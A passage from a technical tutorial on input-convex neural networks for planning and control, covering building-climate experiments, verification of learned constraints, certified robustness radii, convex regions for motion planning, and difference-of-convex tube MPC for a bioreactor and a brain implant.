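The 2026 transformer paper compares the convex transformer with a convex LSTM and with ordinary versions of both. The tests simulated an apartment block in Spain and an office building in Greece, both in summer. The offices are the more informative test because the apartments had no mechanical cooling, so the planner had little influence there. With an eight-hour horizon, the convex transformer found plans 5.8 times faster than the convex LSTM in the apartments and 5.3 times faster in the offices, with comparable cost and comfort. The convex transformer also trained without numerical failures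 in all 60 runs, while the convex LSTM produced invalid numbers in 11 of its 60.

Convexity reduced accuracy most when forecasting electricity use. In the apartments, the convex transformer explained 59% of the variation in electricity use, compared with 89% for the ordinary transformer. For the worst-predicted room temperature, the figures were 98% and 99%. The gap for electricity was smaller in the offices, at 82% and 87%. Because the planner minimises predicted electricity cost, errors in the electricity forecast directly affect its objective.

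Only Bünning and colleagues controlled a real building. They ran two five-day experiments, with a fully convex network in one bedroom and a partially convex one in the other. Each seven-hour forecast consisted of three 20-minute steps followed by two three-hour steps, because longer steps gave better long-range forecasts. A laptop solved each problem in less than ten seconds.

The partially convex network cooled its bedroom to the lower night-time limit exactly on time every evening, while the fully convex network tended to cool its bedroom more than necessary. Bünning and colleagues think this suggests the extra flexibility helps, but note that the rooms and days differed. They also didn't test an unrestricted network in the same rooms, so we can't tell from these experiments whether convexity improved comfort. Temperatures stayed within the comfort limits except during the problems with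 open blinds and lost connections described earlier. These measurements are direct evidence about the real system for two rooms and ten days, but the same results would be equally strong evidence for a planner with a non-convex network.

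## Can a convex model be checked over a whole region of states?

Ten days of measurements in two bedrooms cover only the temperatures that occurred on those days. A stronger guarantee has to cover every state in some region. For example, a robot's position may be known only to within half a metre, and a proof that the next planning problem will have a solution (claim 4) must hold for every state the system might be in by then. For a learned constraint, this means proving that ĉ(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the region.

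Checking a region means showing that no point in it has ĉ(x) > 0, which requires finding the maximum of ĉ over the region. Planning requires only one point where ĉ(x) ≤ 0, which a planner can look for by minimising ĉ. Convexity makes the minimum easy to find, but finding the maximum can take time that doubles with each added input variable.

### Planning and checking want opposite shapes

If ĉ is concave, meaning that −ĉ is convex, the difficulty moves from checking to planning. A linear program can find and certify the largest value of ĉ, because that value is minus the smallest value of −ĉ. But the unsafe set is now convex, like a solid obstacle, and the planner has to find a point outside it.

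| Learned constraint ĉ ≤ 0 | Finding one safe point | Checking a whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Convex ĉ (convex safe set) | Easy: minimise a convex function | Hard with many inputs |
| Concave ĉ (convex unsafe set) | Hard with many inputs | Easy: maximise a concave function |

The post on the track from earlier has the concave constraint 0.25 − x² ≤ 0. Between 0.6 and 1, the left side is largest at 0.6, where it equals −0.11, so every position in that range is safe. Planning with this constraint is less reliable. If the robot may choose any position from −0.2 to 1, a downhill search that starts at −0.1 moves left and stops at −0.2, which violates the constraint, even though every position from 0.5 to 1 is safe.

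The apartment's two temperature limits show the same tradeoff. With a convex forecast, the lower limit of 22 °C could make planning nonconvex, but it is easy to check over a whole region because this only requires minimizing a convex function. The upper limit of 25 °C is convenient for planning but harder to check over a region.

Only affine functions are both convex and concave, so no curved constraint makes both problems easy in general.

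### The corner rule

On a box, a convex function takes its largest value at a corner. If every input but one is held fixed, ĉ is convex in the remaining input, so it is largest at one end of that input's range. Moving the input to that end never lowers ĉ. Doing this for each input in turn leads from any point in the box to a corner where ĉ is at least as large.

The convex function ĉ(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1.5 equals −0.5 at all four corners of the box where both inputs run from −0.5 to 0.5, so the whole box is safe, with a margin of 0.5. If the inputs run from −1 to 1, the value at each corner is 0.5, so the box isn't safe and any corner is a counterexample. The rule gives no false alarms, because every corner is itself a state in the box. The rule fails without convexity. In the post example, 0.25 − x² is −0.75 at both ends of the track and 0.25 in the middle, so checking only the ends would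 miss the unsafe states.

The proof changes one input at a time, so ĉ only has to be convex in each input separately. This is weaker than the joint convexity a planner needs. The one-unit LSTM cell from the previous section, with output ReLU(b)·(1 + ReLU(a)), is convex in a and b separately, so an engineer can check it at corners, although a planner can't rely on it because it isn't jointly convex.

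The corner rule covers less when a network is only partially input-convex. If the apartment's forecast is not constrained to be convex in the amount of sunshine, testing it at no sunshine and full sunshine doesn't bound its value at half sunshine. The rule then covers a range of cooling levels only for one known amount of sunshine, and checking a range of sunshine requires another method.

### Counting corners

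A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about a billion for thirty. At a million network evaluations per second, checking every corner takes 18 minutes for thirty inputs and 36 years for fifty.

Convexity makes the check much easier when the model has few inputs. For an unrestricted ReLU network, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes an exact check that goes through every region on which the network is affine. The number of regions can grow like the network's width raised to a power, where the exponent is the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs. For three inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, this is 100⁶, or a trillion, compared with eight corners for a convex network. The paper also proves that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm for unrestricted networks can avoid an exponent that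 grows with the number of inputs, even if it only has to approximate the answer to within any fixed factor. These are worst cases, and practical verifiers based on bound propagation, which a later section covers, often finish much sooner.

With many inputs, it is natural to hope for a method that finds the worst corner without visiting them all. A short argument shows why no fast method is likely to work for every ICNN. Take a network of points, some of them joined by lines, and give each point i an input xᵢ between −1 and 1. Let f(x) be the sum of ½|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of points that a line joins. This is an ICNN with one hidden layer, since

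|xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)

and every output weight is positive. At a corner of the box, each input is −1 or 1, which splits the points into two groups, and f counts the lines that run between the groups. The maximum of f is therefore the largest number of lines that any split can cut. For a triangle it is 2.

Computing this number for an arbitrary network of points is called MAX-CUT. It is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation for machine learning similarly use MAX-CUT to show that optimising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard. The minimum of f, by contrast, is 0, at any point where all the inputs are equal.

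A planner with a convex model can get a short certificate whether or not a plan exists. When the check covers a whole region, one bad corner is enough to prove that the region fails, but there is in general no short proof that a region passes, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Balls

Engineers often state a measurement error as a distance, which makes the region a ball instead of a box. Checking a ball can be much harder, even with few inputs. The simplest ICNN is a sum of terms ReLU(aᵣ·x) with no biases. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that this network's steepest slope is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up a subset of the weight vectors aᵣ. This length is also the network's largest value on the ball of radius 1 around zero. For |x₁| + |x₂|, the weight vectors are (1, 0),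 (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The longest sums, such as (1, 1), have length √2, or about 1.41, and the function reaches this value on the unit ball at about (0.71, 0.71).

A set of n hidden units has 2ⁿ subsets, but geometry rules out most of them. For d inputs, on the order of n^(d−1) remain, and the known exact methods check essentially all of them. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, that is about 10¹⁸ candidates, while a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners regardless of the number of hidden units.

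Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, assuming a standard conjecture, the running time of any exact method must include the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, use a different construction to prove a slightly stronger result, which implies that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible exact method. They count three other independent proofs from the same period, one by an automated AI pipeline, so the result doesn't depend on a single proof.

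An approximate answer takes less computation. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a method that reaches a fixed relative accuracy by trying a grid of directions and choosing the best subset of weights for each. The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the computation grows only polynomially with the network's size. A fixed accuracy is enough for a safety check unless the maximum is very close to the limit. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also prove that the computation must grow faster with accuracy when there are more inputs. Another option is to enclose the ball in a box and check its corners, but in ten dimensions those corners are 3.2 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the check may reject a safe ball.

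### Regions with fewer corners

The corner rule also holds for any region made up of the weighted averages of finitely many points, if ĉ is convex in all inputs together. The check takes one evaluation per corner, so shapes with fewer corners need fewer evaluations.

A diamond is the set where |x₁| + … + |xₙ| is at most r. It has only 2n corners, each with one input at r or −r and the others at zero. Checking a diamond in thirty dimensions takes 60 evaluations, compared with about a billion for a box. But the diamond is much smaller than a box of the same width. Covering the thirty-dimensional box with sides from −0.5 to 0.5 would require a diamond with r = 15, whose corners would lie far outside the states of interest. Using a diamond therefore saves work only if a diamond-shaped region is useful in itself.

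*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* finds the same pattern for sensitivity. If the size of an input change is measured as the sum of the individual changes, an ICNN's largest sensitivity takes polynomial time to compute, at any depth. If it is measured as the largest individual change, the paper's method solves one linear program for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns.

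The structure of the network can also reduce the number of corners to check. If ĉ is a sum of ten functions that each depend on three separate inputs, the engineer can maximise each function separately, which takes 80 evaluations instead of a billion. If ĉ never falls when an input rises, only the upper end of that input's range matters. The sign rule from the previous section guarantees this for every state that the network feeds back. Bünning and colleagues' fully convex network has no negative weights on its inputs, so its highest forecast over any box occurs when every input is at its upper limit. One evaluation therefore checks the whole box, whatever the number of inputs. This check requires only monotonicity, so it would also work for a non-decreasing network that isn't convex.

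### A certified radius around one point

When the unsafe set is convex, a single evaluation of the network and its slope certifies a whole ball. Let f be a convex function that is positive at safe states and at most zero inside an obstacle. In the usual notation the constraint is c = −f, which is concave, so this is the easy region check. Let g be a subgradient of f at x, meaning the slope of a plane that touches f at x and never rises above it. Then for any displacement δ,

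f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + g·δ ≥ f(x) − ‖g‖‖δ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The left-hand inequality is the tangent bound, and the right-hand one holds because g·δ is lowest when δ points directly against g. So f stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < f(x)/‖g‖.

The function f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 represents the obstacle |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. At the point (2, 1), f is 2 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. This is the exact distance to the obstacle, whose nearest point is (1, 0). A robot at (2, 1) whose position is uncertain by up to 1.4 is therefore clear of the learned obstacle.

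The radius never exceeds the true distance, but it can be shorter. At (2.5, 0.5), the value and slope are the same as at (2, 1), so the radius is again 1.41, though the true distance is 1.58. At a kink, the radius depends on which subgradient the software returns. At (3, 0), the subgradients are (1, s) for any s from −1 to 1. With s = 1 the radius is 1.41, and with s = 0 it is 2, the exact distance. The shortest subgradient gives the largest radius, so it would help to search for it, as Liu, Hu and Peng do to certify an optimum. A planner that needs the exact distance can solve a convex problem to find the obstacle's nearest point.

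The formula doesn't work from inside a convex safe set. Take ĉ(x) = max(x − 1, 100x − 2), with ĉ ≤ 0 meaning safe. At x = 0 the value is −1 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives a safe distance of 1, but the boundary is only 0.02 away. The formula fails because the tangent bounds a convex function from below, while proving that nearby states are safe requires a bound from above. An upper bound on the slope everywhere provides one. Here the steepest slope is 100, which certifies a distance of 0.01. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, and Das and colleagues, show that the exact steepest slope is hard to compute for an ICNN with many inputs. With n inputs, it takes less computation to check the 2n corners of a diamond centered on the state, each at distance r. If ĉ ≤ 0 at every corner, the ball of radius r/√n inside the diamond is also safe.

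### Feature-convex networks

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) introduced this one-sided certificate for classifiers. In malware detection, an attacker alters a malicious file until the classifier accepts it as harmless, and has no reason to do the opposite, so only the "malware" answer needs protection. A convex score that is positive for malware provides this protection, because the set of files classed as harmless is then convex and the radius measures the distance to that set.

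Convex sets may fit the data badly, so Pfrommer and colleagues allow a fixed transformation φ before the convex network. For one image task they used φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is an average over the dataset. If φ stretches distances by at most a factor L, the certified radius is f(φ(x))/(L‖g‖), where g is the slope of f at φ(x).

The combined score no longer has to be convex in x. For example, let φ(x) = |x| and f(v) = |v − 2| − 0.5. The score ||x| − 2| − 0.5 describes two obstacles, from 1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to −1.5, which no convex score could do. At x = 0 the score is 1.5, and both L and the slope's length are 1, so the certified radius is 1.5, exactly the distance to the obstacle on each side. The certificate therefore still holds when the score is not convex in x, although a planner would lose its guarantee of global optimality.

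Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two-class problems: handwritten 3s and 8s, images made from the bytes of malware files, shirts and T-shirts, and cats and dogs. The average time in seconds to certify one input was as follows.

| Method | Digits | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Randomised smoothing, Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 112 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
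| α,β-CROWN | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | not run | 0.045 | 0.044 |

Randomised smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. α,β-CROWN verifies general networks, but its times are for testing a single radius, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave it a smaller network to keep the computation manageable. Cayley layers limit a network's steepest slope by design, and on the digits they were faster than the convex network.

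When distance was measured as the sum of the changes to all pixels, the convex networks' certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks. On malware, they were about a hundred times larger than those of randomised smoothing. Each pixel in the malware task stands for one byte, so a radius of r means that changing any r bytes won't let an attacker escape detection. Pfrommer and colleagues don't expect an immediate practical effect, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes. When distance was measured as Euclidean distance or as the largest change to any pixel, the radii were comparable to the other methods' but not the best.

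The convex classifier's weakness on cats and dogs was its accuracy. Without the transformation, it reached only 73.4% on its own training images, where guessing would give about 50%. Yet an ICNN with 100% training accuracy must exist, because Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat in the training set is a weighted average of the dogs. Current training methods don't find such a network, and they leave doing so as an open problem.

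In a planner, the network's sign convention determines whether the radius applies to safe or unsafe states. An ICNN trained so that ĉ ≤ 0 means "safe" gives a radius around unsafe states, which is how far the system must move before it could become safe. To get a radius around safe states, the engineer has to train the network to be positive outside a convex obstacle. In either case, the radius covers errors in the position, but errors in the learned shape of the obstacle need a separate bound.

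### Between two waypoints

A planner usually checks its constraints at separate points in time, but the system also has to be safe between them. A convex constraint has a convex safe set, so the straight segment between two safe waypoints is also safe.

The function ĉ(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1.5 is convex and equals −0.1 at both waypoints, (1.2, 0.2) and (−0.4, 1). These two evaluations are enough to show that ĉ is at most −0.1 everywhere on the line segment between them. At the midpoint, (0.4, 0.6), it is −0.5. Without convexity, a path between two safe points can be unsafe. In the post example, −1 and 1 are both safe, but the straight path between them runs through the post.

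Real systems rarely move in straight lines, but a limit on acceleration bounds how far they stray. If the acceleration never exceeds a, a system that takes T seconds to travel between two waypoints stays within aT²/8 of where it would be if it moved between them in a straight line at constant speed. For a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, this is 0.0625 m. With positions in metres, the steepest slope of |x₁| + |x₂| is √2, so the deviation can raise ĉ by at most 0.088. Both waypoints have a margin of 0.1, so the whole curved path stays within the learned limit.

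A planner can also verify a whole path from a few points by using Bézier curves. Every point on a cubic Bézier curve is a weighted average of its four control points. Because ĉ is convex, if ĉ ≤ 0 at those four points, then ĉ ≤ 0 along the whole curve.

A segment can cross a convex obstacle even if both its ends are outside. For example, (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5) are both outside the obstacle |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, but the segment between them crosses it. The tangent bound can still help to rule out such crossings, because it certifies a whole half-plane rather than just a ball. At (2, 1), it shows that every point with x₁ + x₂ > 1 is outside the obstacle, so if two waypoints lie in that half-plane, the segment between them is safe. The point (−2, 0.5) isn't in the half-plane, since its coordinates add up to −1.5, so a planner that relies on this bound would need to go around the obstacle in shorter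 stages.

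## What can be done when obstacles or dynamics are not convex?

When a robot can safely pass an obstacle on either side, a convex constraint either permits a collision or forbids at least one of the safe routes, as it did for the post on the track. Suppose the robot drives from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) past a round obstacle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and let y be the height at which it crosses the line x = 0. Crossing at y = 1.2 or y = −1.2 is safe, but the average of these heights is 0, the middle of the obstacle. If a convex ĉ is at most 0 at both safe heights, it is also at most 0 at their average, so it permits the collision.

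The same argument applies to plans with hundreds of waypoints, and to choices of timing, such as merging ahead of a lorry or behind it. It can also apply to methods that average plans. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws many noisy candidate trajectories, corrects some of them to avoid the obstacles, and moves towards a weighted average. If half the candidates pass on each side of an obstacle, that average can collide with it even when every candidate is safe. The risk falls as the noise shrinks and the candidates move closer together.

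Learned constraints often have this shape. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer from videos how far a tracked point p must stay from the centre q of another object. Their constraint is ρ − ‖p − q‖² ≤ 0, where ρ is the learned minimum squared distance. In the plane, with ρ = 1 and q at the origin, this becomes x² + y² ≥ 1, the constraint for the round obstacle above.

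Engineers can split the free space into convex pieces, replace only part of a learned function with its tangent, or linearise the whole problem repeatedly.

### Convex pieces of free space

The half-planes x ≥ 1, x ≤ −1, y ≥ 1 and y ≤ −1 are convex and clear of the round obstacle. Together they cover most of the free space, but they leave out some safe points, such as (0.8, 0.8). Adding more regions would cover more of the free space.

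IRIS, an algorithm by Robin Deits and Russ Tedrake, grows such a region from a safe starting point:

1. Place a small ellipse around the starting point.
2. For each obstacle, find the point that the ellipse would touch first if it grew, and draw a line through that point with the obstacle on the far side.
3. Find the largest ellipse inside the polygon that these lines enclose.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the ellipse stops growing.

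In three dimensions, planes and ellipsoids replace lines and ellipses. For the round obstacle and a circle around (1.5, 0), step 2 gives the line x = 1.

Convex obstacles allow an exact certificate, because a separating line a·x = b proves that the region and the obstacle don't overlap. This also works for a learned obstacle, defined as the set where an ICNN f is at most 0. A linear program finds the maximum of a·x on this set, and the program's dual multipliers prove that a·x is never larger there. If the maximum is below b, the region a·x ≥ b is clear of the learned obstacle.

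Planning for robot arms is harder because the planner chooses joint angles, and even a box in the room becomes a curved shape in those coordinates. One extension of IRIS rewrites the joint angles so that the arm's position is a ratio of polynomials. It then proves that the arm and the obstacles are separated by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. A third party can check the proof by expanding the squares, so it is exact apart from rounding, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

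Faster versions look for collisions with a local search or random samples. Failing to find a collision does not prove that a region is collision-free, but random sampling can support a probabilistic statement. If more than 1% of a region's volume collides, the chance that 459 independent random samples all miss the collisions is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1%. An algorithm that trims the region and tests again must divide the allowed failure probability among its tests.

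Even a correct statement of this kind allows up to 1% of the volume to be unsafe, and a planner doesn't choose positions at random. Short paths tend to run along the edges of regions, near the obstacles, where any remaining collisions are likely to be. The planner should therefore also check its chosen path for collisions.

### Choosing a route through the regions

Once the planner has fixed the order in which to visit the regions, choosing points or curves inside each region to minimise the path length can be a convex problem. If a curve's Bézier control points all lie inside a region, the whole curve is safe, as explained in the previous section. But the order is a discrete choice, and the number of possible orders can grow exponentially with the number of regions.

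The graph of convex sets, a framework by Tobia Marcucci and colleagues, optimizes the order of the regions and the robot's positions within them together. Each region is a node, and an edge joins two regions if the robot can move directly from one to the other. Each edge has an on/off variable. The relaxation lets these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem convex.

Suppose a wall along x = 0 has two gaps, one from y = 1 to y = 2 and one from y = −2 to y = −1. The robot has to get from (−2, 0) to (2, 0). The shortest path through the upper gap crosses at (0, 1) and has length 2√5, or about 4.47. The shortest path through the lower gap has the same length.

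A relaxation that averages the two crossing points would return a path of length 4 straight through the wall. The graph of convex sets instead gives each fraction of the path its own crossing point within its own gap and counts each fraction's length separately. Splitting the path equally between the gaps then gives a total length of ½ × 4.47 + ½ × 4.47 = 4.47. No fractional solution is shorter, so the relaxation proves that 4.47 is the minimum.

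The bound becomes looser when routes merge. Suppose we add a second wall along x = 2, with a gap from y = −2 to y = 2, and move the target to (4, 0). The two half-paths can now cross the second wall at y = 1 and y = −1, and the relaxation continues from their average, y = 0. The relaxed path has total length √5 + 2 + 2, or 6.24. A real path through the upper gap in the first wall has length √5 + √17, or 6.36. This path is optimal, but the planner can prove only that it is at most about 0.12 longer than the best path. Branching on the choice of gap in the first wall would close the difference.

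This is a global guarantee (claim 1), but only for paths that stay in the chosen regions. A shorter path may run through free space that no region covers. If the relaxation has no solution, no path exists through these regions, but one may exist elsewhere. The guarantee also requires costs, such as length, and limits to be convex in the path. Nonlinear dynamics would violate this requirement by introducing curved equalities again.

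### Replacing one part by its tangent

Write the learned constraint as ĉ = g − h, where g and h are both convex. Only −h makes the constraint nonconvex. A tangent h_L of h never rises above h, so

ĉ(x) = g(x) − h(x) ≤ g(x) − h_L(x).

The right-hand side is convex, and any x that makes it at most 0 also satisfies ĉ(x) ≤ 0. The planner can therefore solve a convex problem whose solutions all meet the learned constraint.

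For the round obstacle, g = 1 and h = x² + y². At (1.5, 0), h is 2.25 and its gradient is (3, 0), so the tangent is 2.25 + 3(x − 1.5), or 3x − 2.25. Requiring 1 − (3x − 2.25) ≤ 0 gives x ≥ 1.083, a half-plane that lies entirely outside the obstacle.

The planner can now linearise again at its new position. If the objective is to be as far left as possible, the planner moves to x = 1.083, where the new tangent gives x ≥ 1.0032, and later iterations approach x = 1. The current position always satisfies the next constraint, because a tangent equals the function at the point where it touches. Every later position is therefore safe according to the learned model and at least as good on the objective as the one before, so the planner can stop after any iteration with a plan that meets claim 2.

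The guarantee of optimality is weaker. Suppose the robot is choosing a place to park, as close as possible to (−2, 0), and the search starts at (1.5, 0). The method moves to 1.083, then 1.0032, and ends at (1, 0), a distance of 3 from the target, even though the target is safe. It stops there because the first-order conditions for an optimum hold. But (1, 0) isn't even a local minimum, since moving along the edge of the obstacle in either direction brings the robot closer to the target. If the search starts at (1.5, 0.1) instead, the same method works its way around the obstacle and reaches (−2, 0) in five steps.

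Training two ICNNs together and subtracting their outputs, as *CDiNN* does, gives a difference of convex functions. The split isn't unique, and a poor one makes the safe region smaller. For example, adding 5(x² + y²) to both g and h leaves the obstacle unchanged but shrinks the safe region at (1.5, 0) from a half-plane to a disc of radius 0.58 around (1.8, 0). Ordinary training error depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so it doesn't discourage such splits.

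### Bounding a state from both sides

Learned dynamics need a bound on each side, because a state can be too high or too low. Let the next state be

x⁺ = f₁(x, u) − f₂(x, u) + w,

where f₁ and f₂ are convex and w is an unknown disturbance between w_min and w_max. Let L₁ and L₂ be tangents of f₁ and f₂ at a reference state and control. Since f₂ ≥ L₂, replacing f₂ by L₂ can only raise the forecast. Since f₁ ≥ L₁, replacing f₁ by L₁ can only lower it. Therefore

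L₁ − f₂ + w_min ≤ x⁺ ≤ f₁ − L₂ + w_max.

The upper bound is convex in x and u together, and the lower bound is concave. If the planner chooses numbers a and b such that

- b ≥ f₁ − L₂ + w_max, and
- a ≤ L₁ − f₂ + w_min,

both inequalities are convex constraints, and the next state lies between a and b. The planner can then require a to be at least the lower limit on the state and b to be at most the upper limit. This deals with the lower limits that made planning nonconvex in the section on predictions over several steps.

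If the current state is uncertain, the inequalities must hold for every state in an interval. By the corner rule from the previous section, checking both bounds at the interval's two ends is enough.

For example, the dynamics x⁺ = x − 0.5x² + u can be written as f₁ − f₂, with f₁ = x + u and f₂ = 0.5x². Suppose u = 0 and x is between 0.8 and 1.2. Replacing f₂ with its tangent at the reference state x = 1, which is x − 0.5, gives a constant upper bound of 0.5. The lower bound is smallest at the two ends of the interval, where it is 0.48. The next state therefore lies between 0.48 and 0.5, which is the exact range here. A disturbance of up to 0.05 in either direction widens this range to between 0.43 and 0.55.

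Repeating this calculation over the horizon gives a tube, a sequence of sets that contains every trajectory the disturbances could produce.

### Tube planners for a bioreactor and a brain implant

*Handling nonlinearities and uncertainties of fed-batch cultivations with difference of convex functions* (Krausch, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a simulated reactor that produces penicillin. The cells grow fastest at a nutrient concentration of 0.5 grams per litre and more slowly above or below it, so a single convex network can't represent their growth rate.

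With several states, the shape of the tube matters. By the paper's count, a box around the reactor's four states requires 32 inequalities per step, while a simplex, the four-dimensional version of a triangle, requires five. But the simplex is much larger. If each state can vary by ±1, the smallest simplex of the shape used in the paper that contains this box lets any one state rise by 7, and the planner has to keep that extra region within the limits too.

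A later version by Krausch, Doff-Sotta and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning adaptive Model Predictive Control of Fed-Batch Cultivations*, works as follows:

1. Start from a reference trajectory over the next 25 hours.
2. Linearise the two networks around it, and solve a convex problem for changes to the feed rate and the size of the tube, with every corner of the tube inside the limits.
3. Simulate the new feed rates to get a new reference, and repeat if time allows.
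4. Apply the first feed rate for an hour, measure the state and start again.

The state inequalities printed in the paper are reversed, but the tube conditions that the planner enforces have the correct signs.

If simulating the new reference makes the next problem infeasible, the planner uses the previous reference, shifted forward by an hour, because the old tube still contains the real state. At the end of the horizon, the nutrient concentration must have stayed low for five hours. A constant small feed is then supposed to keep every state within its limits. Krausch and colleagues conclude that a solution at the start guarantees one at every later hour (claim 4), and that the limits hold at every hourly measurement even if the planner runs only one iteration each time.

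Both conclusions depend on the disturbance bounds, which came from validation data, and on the end condition, which was identified from simulations. The networks learned from samples of known equations, and the planner still uses those equations to simulate each new reference. The experiment therefore tests the planning method more than it tests learning from a real reactor.

Krausch and colleagues also write that the iterations converge to "an optimal solution" if there is no model uncertainty and no limit on the number of iterations, relying on Lishkova and Cannon's *A successive convexification approach for robust receding horizon control* (2023). We should read "optimal" as locally optimal, because linearising around one trajectory gives no information about better trajectories far away.

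Another way to build the tube is to train a separate pair of networks for each step of the horizon, so that errors don't have to pass from one step to the next. Steffen and Cannon (2025) did this in *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* for an implant that suppresses abnormal brain activity. They combined recordings from four patients with a simulated response to stimulation. In 50 simulations, the planner kept activity closer to the target than two simpler controllers and a planner with a linear model did.

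Over five steps, separate networks had a lower average error than repeated one-step forecasts, but from the third step on their largest error was higher, which matters more for a tube. Steffen and Cannon set the disturbance bounds at the 80th percentile of the training errors, so about one training prediction in five fell outside them at each step. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee that brain activity stays within its limits, and rely on direct limits on the stimulation to keep the patient safe.

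### A single convex problem

In *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems*, Badalamenti, Borja-Conde and colleagues (2026) linearise once, at a point they choose in advance, instead of updating the reference trajectory at each iteration. At each time step, the planner finds the global optimum of one convex problem, which gives a control for every corner of the tube. Any state between the corners is a weighted average of them. The planner averages the corner controls with the same weights, and the convexity of the bounds guarantees that the resulting control also works.

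Convexity also helps to prove that the next planning problem will have a solution. The planner needs a permanent set, one that the system can stay in forever despite the disturbances. It also requires that the last set of the tube can move slightly towards this permanent set. At the next time step, the planner can then drop the first set of the old tube and add a new one at the end, a weighted average of the old last set and the permanent set. Both of these sets, with their controls, satisfy the constraints, and because the constraints are convex, the average does too. Badalamenti and colleagues use this argument to prove that a solution will continue to exist at each step (recursive feasibility), provided that the disturbances and uncertain parameters stay within their stated ranges.

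The drawback is that the bounds are looser far from the fixed point. The example is an oscillator with known equations and a spring whose stiffness changes with position. The bounds are tight near position 0, but at position −2 the upper bound on the next velocity is 0.92 too high, while the permitted velocities only run from −2 to 2. The global optimum is therefore the best plan that the loose bounds allow, and the original model may permit better ones. The proof requires only a difference of convex functions, so it would also cover the difference of two ICNNs, but the experiments didn't test that.

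### Linearisations that can leave the safe set

Replacing all or part of a constraint with a tangent is safe only if every point that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the original. Linearising the entire constraint does not guarantee this. The table compares that method with linearising only the part that makes the constraint nonconvex.

| Safe set | Point | Linearise everything | Linearise only the nonconvex part |
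|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² ≥ 1 | (1.5, 0) | x ≥ 1.083 | x ≥ 1.083 |
| x² + y² ≤ 1 | (0.5, 0) | x ≤ 1.25 | x² + y² ≤ 1 |
| x² − y² ≥ 1 | (1.5, 0) | x ≥ 1.083 | y² ≤ 3x − 3.25 |

Every set in the last column lies inside the true safe set. Full linearisation gives such a set only in the first row. In the second row it permits (1.2, 0), which is outside the unit disc, and in the third it permits (1.2, 2), where x² − y² is −2.56.

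Even when an obstacle is approximated safely, errors in the predicted dynamics can make a plan unsafe. For each convex obstacle, He and colleagues restrict positions to a half-space that lies entirely outside it, so any position that meets this constraint avoids the obstacle. But their planner uses a linear approximation to predict the positions that its controls will produce, so the actual positions may fall outside the half-space.

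Suppose the robot's position is x = 1.5 − u² and y = 0, and the safe half-plane is x ≥ 1.083. The slope at u = 0 is zero, so a linear approximation there predicts x = 1.5 for every u. It permits u = 0.9, which puts the robot at x = 0.69, inside the obstacle. Keeping the convex term u² gives the correct condition, u² ≤ 0.417. The method of He and colleagues simulates the corrected controls again with the full dynamics and repeats the correction, but it caps the number of repetitions, so the final trajectory still needs a collision check.

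### Successive convexification of a learned world model

Successive convexification linearises the whole problem around a trial plan, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats from that solution. It works with any sufficiently smooth network because it doesn't require a difference of convex functions. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* applies this method to a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The planner works in a space of 32 numbers that a network computes from the robot's sensors.

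At each time step, the planner does the following:

1. It draws and refines random action sequences in six rounds of 512, and starts from the result or from its previous plan, whichever scores better.
2. It linearises the learned dynamics, reward, long-run value and safety constraint around that plan.
3. It solves a convex problem that penalises large changes. The problem may break the linearised dynamics and safety constraint at a high penalty, so it always has a solution.
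4. It runs the new actions through the original networks and accepts them only if the penalised objective improves by at least a quarter of the predicted amount. Otherwise it increases the penalty on large changes.
5. It stops when the changes become very small, or after 40 iterations.

The convergence argument requires networks whose slopes change gradually, so the design uses smooth activations and can also limit the size of each layer's weights. For a typical three-layer network with these limits, the paper proves that the linearisation error is at most 52 times the squared length of a step. The bound is 0.52 for a step of 0.1 and 0.0052 for a step of 0.01. It is a worst case, and the planner relies on the test in step 4 instead. The method also needs recorded data that include violations, and sensors that measure the distance to the nearest hazard.

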